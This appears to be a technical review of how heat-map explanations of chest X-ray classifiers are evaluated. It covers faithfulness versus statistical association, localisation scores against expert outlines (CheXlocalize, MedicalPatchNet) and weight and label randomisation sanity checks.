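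Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that in most uses of explainable AI "the goal is to explain the model itself". They compared two versions of Shapley values. The interventional version breaks the correlations between features and credits only those that the model uses. The observational version keeps the correlations, so it can credit a feature that the model doesn't use, which is the opposite of the mistake that worries Haufe. When Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths within five years without giving it body mass index, the observational version still assigned importance to body mass index because it correlates with other features.

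They then tested both versions on loan applications. For each applicant, they set the highest-ranked features to average values and measured how far the predicted risk of default fell. It fell much further with the interventional ranking. Measuring the model's own output favours explanations of the model, but that output is what matters to an applicant who wants to know how to get a loan from this bank.

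For biological discovery, Chen and colleagues preferred the observational version. Using real gene measurements from leukaemia patients, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes for a model that selects a few features from each correlated group. Chen and colleagues concluded that the choice of version should depend on the application. But neither version has the statistical association property. Wilming and colleagues calculated both for the two-feature example, and both gave X₂ a non-zero score.

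Part of the dispute is about the word "use". In the worked example, the subtraction removes all the shared noise, so the model's output is statistically independent of X₂, and knowing X₂ alone doesn't help predict it. But changing X₂ while holding X₁ fixed does change the output. Defenders of faithfulness usually have this kind of experiment in mind when they say that a model uses a feature. Examples like this one lead Haufe and colleagues to question what it means for a model to base its decision on a feature. They accept that a developer who wants to delete unused inputs needs a list of the inputs the model uses, but they object to treating that list as an answer to other questions.

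An important qualification of the statistical association property comes from Haufe's own group. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, point out that features can be informative together when none is informative alone. Suppose, to take an invented case, a classifier has to detect hearts on the wrong side of the body, and half of all X-rays are stored as mirror images, regardless of the diagnosis. The heart's position in the picture says nothing by itself, and neither does the position of the marker for the patient's left side. Together they give the answer. A method that tests each feature separately against the label would score both at zero. (Martin and Haufe illustrate the point with the product of two random features. This works if the features are +1 or −1, but not with the values 0 and 1 that they state.)

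The suppressor problem returns when features are considered together. Martin and Haufe simulate patients who eat breakfast before a blood glucose test. Diabetes adds 40 units to the reading, and a breakfast with 60 grams of carbohydrate adds 24, or 0.4 per gram. Ordinary Shapley values make a large breakfast look like evidence against diabetes, because it offers another explanation for a high reading. Their new method, cc-Shapley, gives breakfast a score of zero and assigns the correction to the glucose reading. The method needs a diagram of what causes what, which generally can't be worked out from the data alone. It also needs each variable to mean the same thing throughout the dataset, which image pixels don't, so it is not ready for X-rays.

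### Matching the meaning to the purpose

A developer who checks a classifier for shortcuts should start with model dependence, since a shortcut in the data does no harm if the classifier doesn't use it. Suppose a faithful heat map highlights a chest tube and an empty corner, and the developer finds that only the tube is associated with the label. The tube may then be a shortcut. The corner is probably a suppressor, so removing it could make the classifier worse. The developer still needs medical knowledge to recognize that the tube is a treatment and not a sign of the disease.

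Researchers looking for new signs of a disease need label information, because their question is about patients rather than the classifier. Expert regions are a poor standard for this purpose, because a heat map that reveals an unknown sign would score lower for highlighting something the experts didn't outline. Haufe and colleagues warn that experts may reject a correct explanation for this reason. But label information can't establish a new sign by itself. Chest tubes carry a great deal of it, and Haufe and colleagues describe the statistical association property as necessary but not sufficient.

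Which meaning matters to a clinician depends on what the heat map is for. If it only helps the clinician find the disease, matching disease location is enough, however the program found the spot. If it is meant to reassure the clinician about a prediction, it has to match both disease location and model dependence. Haufe and colleagues expect a radiologist to trust a cancer diagnosis if told that it was based on tissue the radiologist also considers cancerous, but that trust is misplaced if the prediction was based on something else. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue because people ask for an explanation to understand a decision, not to be persuaded that it is correct. A faithful heat map can also cause unjustified distrust. A radiologist who sees the empty corner highlighted may reject a correct prediction,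 unless someone explains that the classifier uses the corner to correct for exposure.

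## Comparing heat maps with regions drawn by experts

A user who wants a heat map to show where a disease is can test it against an expert region, an outline or box that a clinician draws around the visible signs. A localisation score measures how well the two agree, and therefore how plausible the heat map is.

### Collecting the outlines

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven attribution methods with radiologists on ten chest X-ray findings. The study produced the CheXlocalize outlines, and its procedure is a useful template.

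The researcher starts with images that show the disease and were not used to train the classifier. Saporta and colleagues used the 668 images of the CheXpert test set. They left out fractures and one group of pleural findings because fewer than ten images showed each. They also left out pneumonia because it is a clinical diagnosis, not something a radiologist reads directly off the image.

The experts drawing the regions need written instructions, or each will decide alone what counts as part of the disease. In this study, the radiologists knew which findings were present in each image and outlined every separate instance. For support devices, they outlined pacemakers, catheters and tubes but ignored heart monitor wires and stickers on the skin.

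At least two groups of readers should draw outlines independently. For CheXlocalize, two radiologists with 18 and 27 years of experience drew the reference outlines. Three others, with 9 to 18 years of experience, drew benchmark outlines on the same images and marked the single most representative point of each finding. Scoring the benchmark readers against the reference shows how well people do this task, which is needed to judge whether a heat map's score of 0.5 is good or bad.

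Finally, the researcher computes a heat map for each image and finding, stretches it to the size of the X-ray and scores it. Some scores require turning the map into a region by keeping only the pixels above a threshold.

### Hit rate and intersection over union

The hit rate uses only the peak of the heat map, the pixel with the highest value. If the peak lies inside the expert region, the image counts as a hit (hᵢ = 1), and otherwise as a miss (hᵢ = 0). Over N images,

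hit rate = (h₁ + … + h_N) / N

Intersection over union (IoU) compares the whole highlighted region A with the expert region B:

IoU = area of overlap between A and B / total area covered by A or B

The overlap score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the regions don't overlap. Suppose a lesion is a 40-by-40-pixel square, or 1,600 pixels.

| Highlighted region | Overlap | Total area covered | IoU |
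|---|---|---|---|
| 60×60 square centred on the lesion | 1,600 | 3,600 | 0.44 |
| 48×48 square centred on the lesion | 1,600 | 2,304 | 0.69 |
| 40×40 square, shifted sideways by 20 pixels | 800 | 2,400 | 0.33 |
| 20×20 square inside the lesion | 400 | 1,600 | 0.25 |

The 60×60 square contains the entire lesion and extends only ten pixels beyond it on each side. A clinician might find it adequate, yet its IoU is 0.44. The hit rate is less sensitive to size, but it can also mislead here. If the peak of the map falls in the ten-pixel margin, the image counts as a miss, although the IoU is still 0.44.

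Both scores need a baseline. The probability that a randomly chosen point hits a region equals the region's share of the image, which is 1.6% for this lesion in an image of 320 by 320 pixels. A smarter baseline takes into account that some findings, such as an enlarged heart, are nearly always in the same place. For an enlarged heart, a fixed map that marks the middle of the chest in every image could reach a high hit rate without using the classifier. Saporta and colleagues note that findings differ in how much their location varies, and they leave the effect on the scores to future work.

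### Thresholds that use the expert regions

Unlike the hit rate, the usual form of IoU needs a threshold. One option is Otsu's method, which uses only the heat map's values to find the threshold that best separates them into a high and a low group. Another is to try many thresholds on a validation set and keep the one with the best average IoU against the expert regions. Saporta and colleagues tried both and found no significant difference in how the heat maps compared with the human benchmark. Wienholt and colleagues, who trained the patch-based classifier MedicalPatchNet, tuned one threshold per finding on the 234 validation images of CheXlocalize.

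Tuning the threshold is legitimate if the validation and test images are separate, but the resulting IoU no longer describes a method that uses only yes/no labels. A hospital that has only image-level labels can't tune the threshold this way and may get worse regions than the published score indicates.

### The cost of a small sample

Expert outlines are expensive, so test sets are small. For a hit rate h measured on n independent images, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

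h ± 1.96 × √(h(1 − h)/n)

With 100 images and a hit rate of 0.5, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 0.05, or about 0.10, so the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.60. Halving the margin takes four times as many images.

Scoring two methods on the same images makes them easier to compare, because the images on which both hit or both miss cancel out. Suppose one method hits 50 of 100 images and another hits 60. If they disagree on 20 images, with the second method hitting 15 and the first hitting 5, a sign test gives a p-value of about 0.04. If they disagree on 50 images, split 30 to 20, the p-value is about 0.20. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a paper reports only the two hit rates.

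The problem is worse for rare findings. The CheXlocalize test set has only about ten images with a pneumothorax. Wienholt and colleagues report a hit rate of 0.195 for Grad-CAM on this finding, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.5.

### Seven methods against radiologists

The seven methods in the 2022 study were Grad-CAM, its relatives Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM, integrated gradients, occlusion, and two methods that pass relevance backwards through the network, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation. Saporta and colleagues applied the first versions of the test to three kinds of network. Grad-CAM on the DenseNet-121 network generally did best, so they compared that combination with the benchmark radiologists. To avoid penalising the heat maps for wrong predictions, they calculated the main scores only on images where both the reference and the heat map contained a region.

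Averaged over the ten findings, Grad-CAM's IoU was 24.0% below the radiologists' (95% confidence interval 18.2% to 29.6%), and its hit rate was 29.4% below (23.1% to 35.5%). The IoU was significantly lower on five findings and the hit rate on seven. Lung lesions, which include nodules and masses, had the largest gaps, at 76.2% for IoU and 65.9% for hit rate.

Good predictions did not guarantee good localisation. For support devices, the AUC was 0.969, among the highest of the ten findings, but the hit rate was only 0.355. This is probably partly because the heat map was coarse. Grad-CAM produced a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which the researchers stretched over an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide. Each cell covered a square roughly 140 pixels wide, much wider than a catheter.

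The researchers also measured how the size and shape of a finding affected IoU. They rescaled each property to run from 0 to 1 and fitted a separate straight line for each. On the fitted lines, IoU rose by 0.566 from the smallest region to the largest and fell by 0.425 from the most compact to the most elongated. Irregular outlines also scored worse, while the number of separate instances had no significant effect. Grad-CAM therefore did worst on small findings and findings with complicated shapes, which are also the ones a busy doctor is most likely to need help finding.

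Saporta and colleagues also report that localisation improved with the classifier's confidence, and suggest that heat maps may be safer to use when the classifier is confident in a positive prediction. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks because, in the IoU analysis, they replaced the heat map with an empty region whenever the prediction fell below a cutoff, so images with a disease and a low prediction automatically got an IoU of zero. The hit rate doesn't have this problem, but they found that it correlated positively with confidence for only four of the ten findings.

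These results are from 2022 and describe older networks, but they changed how researchers test heat maps, because others could then reuse the same images, outlines and scoring code.

### When the readers disagree

Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the benchmark radiologists on two findings, atelectasis and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material instead of air). Its IoU for consolidation was 128.1% higher. However, the radiologists' hit rate for consolidation was only 0.510, so even when they knew it was present, the point they chose was outside the reference outline about half the time. Grad-CAM did not significantly outperform them on hit rate for any finding, so these results do not show that it locates consolidation better than a radiologist does.

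Readers agreed much better on other findings. Their hit rate was above 0.9 for pneumothorax, support devices, an enlarged heart, and an enlarged mediastinum (the central part of the chest, which contains the heart). It was 0.559 for lung opacity, a broad term for any area of the lung that looks whiter than it should.

IoU exaggerates small differences between readers. If one radiologist draws the 40×40 lesion exactly and another adds a margin of five pixels on each side, the IoU is 1,600/2,500, or 0.64, although both have found the same lesion. The benchmark readers' highest IoU on any finding was 0.720, for an enlarged heart. According to Saporta and colleagues, readers differ because they use their own judgement about where a finding ends, may have trained in places that teach different conventions, and in this task saw the X-ray without the patient's history.

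A human benchmark of this kind mainly measures how consistently readers draw outlines. It is a sensible reference point for a heat map but not an upper limit. When two readers disagree about where a vague finding is, a large blob on the heat map can cover one reader's outline better than the other reader's careful outline does. Researchers should therefore report the agreement between readers separately for each finding. Where that agreement is poor, a low localisation score is weak evidence against the heat map. Averaging the two sets of outlines doesn't help if the readers have outlined different parts of the lung.

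### A classifier made of patches

MedicalPatchNet is a newer attempt to improve on Grad-CAM. Instead of adding an attribution method to an ordinary classifier, Wienholt and colleagues changed the classifier so that its heat map follows directly from its arithmetic. It cuts an image of 512 by 512 pixels into an 8×8 grid of patches and runs the same network on each patch separately. Each patch gets its own logit for each disease. The logit for the whole image is the average:

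Z = (z₁ + … + z₆₄) / 64

The prediction is the sigmoid of Z, and the heat map is the 64 patch logits. A positive logit counts as evidence for the disease and a negative one as evidence against it. Because the network can't combine information from different patches before the average, nothing outside a patch affects its logit. The researchers can also average the maps from copies of the image shifted by a few pixels, which gives a smoother map but requires many more runs.

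With this design, the classifier can't recognise a disease from the combination of two distant signs, such as an enlarged heart together with fluid in both lungs. It also did worse than the ordinary network on pneumonia. If the classifier uses something that affects the entire image, such as the contrast typical of one scanner, all the patches change together and the map doesn't highlight any particular area.

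On the CheXlocalize test set, the benchmark radiologists of the 2022 study had a mean hit rate of 0.814, far above the rates for MedicalPatchNet and for Grad-CAM on the ordinary network. The table gives hit rates for the raw patch logits and for scaled logits, which are multiplied by the prediction for the whole image.

| Finding | MedicalPatchNet, raw | MedicalPatchNet, scaled | Grad-CAM | Radiologists |
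|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 0.794 | 0.498 | 0.195 | 1.000 |
| Support devices | 0.668 | 0.409 | 0.272 | 0.933 |
| Lung lesion | 0.564 | 0.281 | 0.216 | 0.850 |
| Consolidation | 0.482 | 0.540 | 0.516 | 0.510 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.269 | 0.464 | 0.376 | 0.972 |
| Mean of all ten | 0.485 | 0.471 | 0.376 | 0.814 |

The mean weights every finding equally, however few images it has. The raw version beats Grad-CAM on only four of the ten findings, and its overall lead shrinks from 0.11 to 0.06 without pneumothorax, which has about ten images. The scaled version has a slightly lower mean but beats Grad-CAM on nine findings, which is better evidence of a general improvement.

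Grad-CAM's score also varies a great deal between studies. Its hit rate in the 2022 study was about 0.57 (29.4% below 0.814), much higher than in the MedicalPatchNet study and higher than MedicalPatchNet's own hit rate. Both studies used the same test images and expert regions, but Saporta and colleagues averaged the maps of several DenseNet-121 networks, whereas Wienholt and colleagues used a different network. In the 2022 study, a single network had a lower IoU than the averaged maps on all ten findings and a lower hit rate on six. A localisation score therefore depends on both the classifier and the attribution method, and a comparison between methods is fair only if the classifier stays the same. MedicalPatchNet can't meet that condition, because its map comes with its own classifier.

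### Why the IoU ranking reverses

The IoU results for the same study depend on which images the average includes.

| Images included | MedicalPatchNet, scaled | MedicalPatchNet, raw | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives, false positives and false negatives | 0.069 | 0.056 | 0.052 | 0.054 |
| True positives only | 0.168 | 0.164 | 0.227 | 0.238 |

Here, "true positive", "false positive" and "false negative" describe the regions, not the classifier's prediction. In a true positive, the disease is present and part of the heat map is above the threshold. In a false positive, part of the map is above the threshold but the disease is absent. In a false negative, the disease is present but no part of the map is above the threshold. False positives and false negatives always have an IoU of zero because one of the two regions is empty.

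The average over all three groups therefore depends on both how well the regions fit and how often a method highlights something when it should highlight nothing. Suppose one method draws a region on ten images with the disease, with an average IoU of 0.24, and also on 20 healthy images. Its overall average is 2.4/30, or 0.08. Another method has an average IoU of 0.17 on the ten images with the disease but draws a region on five healthy ones. Its overall average is higher, at 1.7/15, or 0.11, even though its regions fit worse.

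A similar effect explains the reversal. Dividing the top row of the table by the bottom row suggests that true positives made up around 40% of the cases for the scaled version of MedicalPatchNet and 23% for Grad-CAM++. These figures are rough because the published numbers are averages over ten findings. MedicalPatchNet had fewer false alarms or missed regions, but Grad-CAM++ fitted the experts' outlines better on true positives.

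Wienholt and colleagues consider the average over all three groups more relevant to clinicians, because it penalises maps that highlight the wrong thing when there is no disease. This is reasonable if the map is supposed to mark disease, but if it is supposed to explain the prediction, the average can penalise it for doing so correctly. In one of their examples, the classifier labelled an X-ray without a pneumothorax as positive, and all the heat maps highlight the chest tube. Each map gets an IoU of zero, even though it shows the user why the classifier was wrong.

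### The "R" marker

Wienholt and colleagues illustrate the main objection to localisation scores with a thought experiment. Suppose that in some dataset every X-ray with a fracture has an "R" marker and every X-ray without one has an "L". A classifier trained on this dataset uses only the marker and is almost always correct. One attribution method highlights the marker, while another highlights random pieces of bone, whether or not anything is broken.

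The method that highlights the marker is faithful, but its hit rate is zero because no fracture lies under the marker. The random method uses no information from the classifier, but some of its highlights land on a fracture by chance. If fractures take up 3% of the bone in an average image, its hit rate is about 0.03. A researcher who compares the two by hit rate will pick the random method. Radiologists who judge the maps by eye may well do the same, since they would also look for a fracture in the bones.

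The example is extreme, but the same problem arises whenever a classifier relies even partly on something outside the diseased area. An explanation method that shows this reliance scores lower than one that omits it. The penalty is largest for the classifiers that users most need to be warned about.

A faithful map can also get a low localisation score when the classifier uses no shortcut. To decide whether a heart is enlarged, a classifier needs only its left and right edges, but radiologists asked to locate the finding naturally outline the entire heart. A map that peaks just outside the outline counts as a miss, and one that covers only the edges gets a low IoU. This may be one reason why the radiologists had a hit rate of 0.972 for this finding, while neither version of MedicalPatchNet reached 0.5.

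### When location is what the user wants

However, many people use heat maps to find disease. Software companies display them to point radiologists to a suspicious area, and researchers use them to produce rough outlines for new datasets. The second use, known as weakly supervised segmentation, aims to get an accurate outline from a classifier that has seen only yes/no labels. A region drawn by an expert is the right standard for both uses. Saporta and colleagues tested how well heat maps locate disease, and their results are a fair measure of Grad-CAM's ability to do so.

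The score is hard to use for judging either the classifier or the faithfulness of the attribution method, because a problem with either can make the heat map miss the expert's region. Saporta and colleagues work through the combinations and show that a high score is ambiguous too.

| The classifier relies on | The heat map is | Localisation score |
|---|---|---|
| The disease | Faithful | Usually high |
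| The disease | Unfaithful | Usually low |
| A shortcut | Faithful | Low |
| A shortcut | Unfaithful | Low, or high if the map favours places where the disease is common |

They call the second row the nightmare scenario, because a bad heat map might lead a hospital to reject a sound classifier. In the third row, the heat map correctly reveals a shortcut, which is what heat maps are meant to do. A user who sees only a low score can't tell these two cases apart. In the last row, a high score gives false reassurance about both the classifier and the map.

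Determining one of the two unknowns would resolve this. MedicalPatchNet partly does so, because it averages the patch logits to produce its prediction. If the patch with the highest logit is far from the disease, the classifier did find its strongest evidence in that patch. Small misses are harder to interpret, because a patch is 64 pixels wide and can contain a small lesion while the peak pixel lies beside the lesion. The smoothed maps also average over shifted copies of the image, so they don't exactly match a single prediction. Researchers can also determine one of the unknowns by building test images in which they control what the classifier can use.

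### How the choice of score changes the result

Experts can mark a lesion with an outline, a box or a single point, and the choice affects the heat map's score. If a lesion is a perfect circle and the heat map matches it exactly, the intersection over union (IoU) is 1 when measured against the outline but π/4, or about 0.79, against the smallest box around it. A thin tube running diagonally across the chest would fill so little of its box that even an exact map would have an IoU close to zero.

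Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026) examined these choices in *Unpacking the Evaluators*. They used brain scans with tumours, chest CT scans of patients with COVID-19, and two sets of artificial images with simple shapes. From each outline they derived a boundary line, a box and a point, so that all four forms described the same object. They scored four attribution methods (Grad-CAM, a sharper variant called guided Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and plain gradients). The measures included hit rate, IoU, the share of a map's total value that lies inside the expert region, and the Hausdorff distance, which is the greatest distance from any point of one region to the nearest point of the other.

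Each measure had a hard version, which applies a threshold to the map, and a soft version, which uses the original values. The soft IoU, for example, replaces the two areas with sums over all pixels:

soft IoU = Σ min(Aᵢ, Bᵢ) / Σ max(Aᵢ, Bᵢ)

Here Aᵢ is the map's value at pixel i, between 0 and 1, and Bᵢ is 1 inside the expert region and 0 outside. If a map has a value of 0.9 in the 40×40 lesion, 0.3 in the surrounding ten-pixel margin and 0 elsewhere, its soft IoU is 1,440/2,200, or 0.65. The hard IoU is 1 at a threshold of 0.5, which keeps only the lesion, and 0.44 at a threshold of 0.2, which counts the margin in full.

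For one of the four methods on the brain scans and three of the four on the chest CT scans, switching between soft and hard versions changed which form of expert region the method agreed with best. On the chest CT scans, the soft and hard rankings were slightly opposed, with a Kendall correlation of −0.17 (1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones). Changing the threshold hardly affected the hit rate, moderately affected IoU and most affected the Hausdorff distance, which can jump if a single stray spot far from the lesion rises above the threshold.

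With only four methods, a change in one of them counts as 25%, so the exact percentages mean little. The rankings also show which form of region suits each method, not which method is best. But the results do show that a localisation score can't be interpreted unless the researcher states the form of the region, the measure and the threshold.

Karagoz and colleagues recommend reporting how stable a score is across thresholds and using several kinds of measure together. They also advise matching the measure to the method, for instance scoring Grad-CAM's compact blobs on their overlap with a region and more scattered maps on their peaks. But a researcher who picks a separate measure for each method after looking at the maps can make almost any method look good, and scores on different measures don't show which method is better. Choosing the measures in advance, according to what the clinician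 needs to see, avoids both problems.

### Larger networks

In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) tested whether larger networks, which can learn more detailed features, have better heat maps. They trained or fine-tuned 11 networks, with 7 million to 303 million weights, three times each on three datasets: chest X-rays of COVID-19, chest X-rays of pneumothorax, and photographs of cats and dogs. All three datasets had outlines for testing.

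Relevance rank accuracy is a score that doesn't require a threshold. If the expert region contains K pixels, the score is the share of the heat map's K highest pixels that lie inside the region. A random map scores about the fraction of the image that the region covers.

Of 90 tests of the effect of network size, 48 showed no significant difference. The largest network in a family had the best score in 11, and a smaller network matched or beat it in the remaining 31. Most of the differences were small, even when significant. Pretraining on other images did not help consistently either. In 60 tests, the pretrained network did significantly better in 15 and significantly worse in 15, with no significant difference in the other 30.

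For pneumothorax, the networks had AUCs between 0.77 and 0.87, but the relevance rank accuracy was between 0.009 and 0.033 for every network and attribution method. The outlines covered 1.4% of the image on average, so a random map would have scored about 0.014. Many of the heat maps did no better, and the best scored only a little more than twice as high.

Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks may use cues outside the outlined area, and the evidence on chest tubes makes that plausible. They also point out that small regions make the score very sensitive to small errors. At the resolution they used, the average pneumothorax covered 709 pixels, and the last feature maps of a standard ResNet are 7 by 7 grids. Each cell of the Grad-CAM map therefore covers 1,024 pixels, more than the average pneumothorax, and an error of one cell can reduce the score to zero. The coarseness of the map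 can't be the whole explanation, because plain gradients and integrated gradients have a value for every pixel and scored about as badly.

Their other score, dual-polarity precision, rewards positive values inside the expert region and negative values outside it. It was of little use for comparing networks. Methods with both positive and negative values, such as integrated gradients, scored close to 0.5 nearly everywhere, about what a random map would score. Grad-CAM has no negative values. A random map with only positive values would score half the region's share of the image, or about 0.15 for the pet photographs, where Grad-CAM scored between 0.155 and 0.225. Cedro and Chlebus compare Grad-CAM with a baseline of zero, which greatly overstates its margin over chance.

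These details limit what the study can show about network size. A third of the 90 tests used the pneumothorax images, on which every network was close to chance, and half used dual-polarity precision. If none of the heat maps in a comparison locates the disease, the comparison can't show whether a larger network uses a more relevant part of the image. The study gives developers no reason to expect better heat maps from a larger network, but it leaves open whether larger networks rely more on the disease itself.

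## Randomising the model or the labels

Randomisation checks work on datasets that have only yes/no labels because they don't need the expert outlines that localisation scores require. The researcher destroys what the classifier has learned and computes the heat map again. If the two maps look the same, the first can't have shown anything the classifier learned.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two such checks. One replaces the classifier's weights with random numbers, and the other trains a new classifier on shuffled labels. ("Saliency map" is another name for a heat map.)

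### Replacing the weights

The weight check has four steps:

1. Compute heat maps for a set of test images with the trained classifier.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers.
3. Compute the heat maps for the same images again and measure how similar they are to the originals.
4. Randomise the next layer down as well, compare again, and continue until the entire network is random.

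Adebayo and colleagues call this cascading randomisation. They also randomised one layer at a time while keeping the others intact, to find out which layers a map depends on.

The plain gradient map of a linear model is its set of weights, so new weights give a new map. By contrast, an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness, uses only the image, so its output would be identical at every step. Adebayo and colleagues found that edge detectors produce pictures strikingly similar to some heat maps, and that the edge detectors' pictures can also highlight parts of an image that seem relevant to the prediction.

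The weight check can be run without expert-marked regions or labels for the test images, but it requires access to the weights, which a hospital that has bought a classifier may not have.

### Shuffling the labels

For the label check, the researcher shuffles the labels of the training images, so that each X-ray gets the diagnosis of a randomly chosen patient. The researcher then trains a new network of the same design on these labels until it gets more than 95% of them right. It can only do this by memorising individual images, and on new images it does no better than chance. The researcher then compares the new network's heat maps with the original network's for the same test images.

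Adebayo and colleagues argue that if a heat map doesn't change after someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, it explains nothing about how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

This check also needs only yes/no labels, but it requires a second training run. The 95% accuracy target can be misleading when a disease is rare. If 1% of the images are labelled positive for pneumonia, a network that always predicts "no" is right 99% of the time without memorising anything, so a researcher should confirm that the network has memorised the images labelled positive.

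### Results of the 2018 study

Adebayo and colleagues ran the weight check on Inception v3, a network trained on everyday photographs, randomising its weights in 17 steps from the output towards the input. They ran both checks on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. Guided backpropagation computes gradients as usual but sets negative values to zero as it passes backwards through the network. The resulting maps are crisp and attractive, but in the weight check they hardly changed however much of the network was random.

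In one medical example, the researchers computed a guided backpropagation map for a network trained to estimate a child's age from a hand X-ray. They then replaced all the network's weights with random numbers and computed the map again. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable.

The integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network, but the signs of the scores had changed. The researchers compared the maps from before and after randomisation using a rank correlation, which measures how similarly the two maps order the pixels by score (0 means no relationship). The correlation stayed high when they ignored the signs, but when they kept the signs it fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers.

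With a black baseline, integrated gradients give black pixels a score of zero and tend to give bright ones a large score, whatever the weights are. In an image of a bird, random weights scramble the signs of the scores but leave the bird's shape visible. A clinician who sees only the size of the scores could mistake an untrained network's map for a real explanation.

Adebayo and colleagues also found a reason why heat maps resemble the output of an edge detector, by analysing a network with a single layer of small filters. In a uniform part of the image, the same filters are active around every pixel, so all the pixels get the same gradient. At an edge, different filters become active and the gradient changes, so the edge shows up in the map even if the filters are random.

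### Eight methods on chest X-rays

Arun, Gaw and colleagues applied the weight check to chest X-rays as one of four criteria in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020). They used 10,675 images from the SIIM-ACR pneumothorax dataset, which has outlines of the disease, and 14,863 from the RSNA pneumonia dataset, which has bounding boxes. They trained their classifiers, Inception v3 and DenseNet-121, only on the yes/no labels.

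The eight methods they tested were plain gradients, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, the two guided methods, SmoothGrad, smooth integrated gradients and XRAI. SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image, and smooth integrated gradients does the same for integrated gradients. XRAI builds on integrated gradients but scores whole regions instead of single pixels.

The first criterion was how well the maps located the disease, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the region marked by experts, and recall is the share of that region that the map highlights. Gradually lowering the threshold for highlighting a pixel traces the curve. A perfect map has an area of 1, and a random map scores about the region's share of the image.

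| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| XRAI (best of the eight) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Smooth integrated gradients (worst of the eight) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of the expert regions | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained on expert regions | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The third row is a fixed picture, the average of all the expert regions in the training and validation sets, which Arun and colleagues used as the "heat map" for every test image. It doesn't depend on the classifier or the patient. For pneumonia, it still beat every method except XRAI. For pneumothorax, XRAI was significantly better than the fixed picture, four methods were significantly worse, and Grad-CAM and the two guided methods did not differ significantly from it. Much of a method's apparent localisation accuracy can therefore come from highlighting where the disease usually appears.

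The networks in the last row (a U-Net for pneumothorax and a RetinaNet for pneumonia) learned from the outlines and boxes, and they located the disease significantly better than any heat map. Arun and colleagues recommend such networks for locating disease. But a developer with only yes/no labels can't train one, and its output would not explain a separate classifier's prediction.

**Random weights.** Arun and colleagues' second criterion was the weight check, which they ran on Inception v3. They compared maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the average, spread and pattern of pixel values in small windows of two pictures. SSIM is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

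A check needs a pass mark because two maps are rarely completely unrelated. For each method, Arun and colleagues took 50 random pairs of maps from the trained classifier, each pair for two different X-rays, and averaged their SSIM. A method passed if the SSIM between the fully random network's map and the original was below this average. They reasoned that randomising the classifier should change a map at least as much as switching to another image does.

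They also compared the AUPRC before and after randomisation. The table shows both results.

| Method | Pneumothorax: weight check | Trained map locates disease better than random-weight map | Pneumonia: weight check | Trained map locates disease better than random-weight map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | Fail | Yes | Pass | Yes |
| SmoothGrad | Fail | No difference | Pass | No, worse |
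| Integrated gradients | Fail | Yes | Fail | No difference |
| Smooth integrated gradients | Fail | No difference | Pass | No, worse |
| Grad-CAM | Pass | Yes | Pass | Yes |
| XRAI | Fail | Yes | Fail | Yes |
| Guided backpropagation | Pass | Yes | Pass | No difference |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Pass | Yes | Pass | Yes |

XRAI located the disease best but failed the weight check on both datasets. Arun and colleagues found that it located the disease significantly better with trained weights than with random ones. Its maps therefore depend on the trained weights, although they interpret the failed check as invariance to them. The failure may instead mean that the maps keep much of their structure when the weights are random, but change enough to make localisation worse.

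SmoothGrad showed the opposite pattern on the pneumonia images. Its maps changed enough to pass the test, but they located the disease better when the network was randomised. Three methods passed on one dataset and failed on the other, so passing on one dataset does not show that a method will pass on another.

Arun and colleagues tested their third criterion, repeatability, by training Inception v3 twice and comparing the maps from the two copies. They tested the fourth, reproducibility, by comparing maps from Inception v3 with maps from DenseNet-121. They set a low threshold at an SSIM of 0.5 and a high threshold at the agreement between two separately trained U-Nets or RetinaNets.

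| Comparison | Pneumothorax, best and worst method | Pneumonia, best and worst method |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of Inception v3 | XRAI 0.643, SmoothGrad 0.176 | XRAI 0.836, SmoothGrad 0.270 |
| Inception v3 and DenseNet-121 | XRAI 0.487, plain gradients 0.169 | XRAI 0.754, SmoothGrad 0.184 |
| High bar | 0.976 | 0.802 |

Only XRAI's repeatability on the pneumonia images exceeded the high threshold. All eight methods failed at least one of the four criteria, so Arun and colleagues called for more scrutiny before anyone uses heat maps in high-risk medical settings.

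These last two criteria are hard to interpret as tests of faithfulness. If two equally accurate networks rely on different features, faithful maps of them should differ. An edge detector, which ignores the network, would be perfectly repeatable. XRAI's high repeatability and its failure in the weight check may both occur because part of the structure in its maps comes from the image and doesn't depend on the weights.

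### Why guided backpropagation passed

Guided backpropagation failed in 2018 but passed on both chest X-ray datasets, and one likely reason is that the studies judged the maps differently. The 2018 study had no numerical pass mark, and guided backpropagation failed because its maps of the same image barely changed after randomisation. Arun and colleagues compared the similarity between those maps with the similarity between maps of different patients. Chest X-rays all show ribs, a heart and a diaphragm in roughly the same places, so maps that trace edges may look alike from one patient to the next. That would raise the limit that the similarity must stay below, making the check easier to pass.

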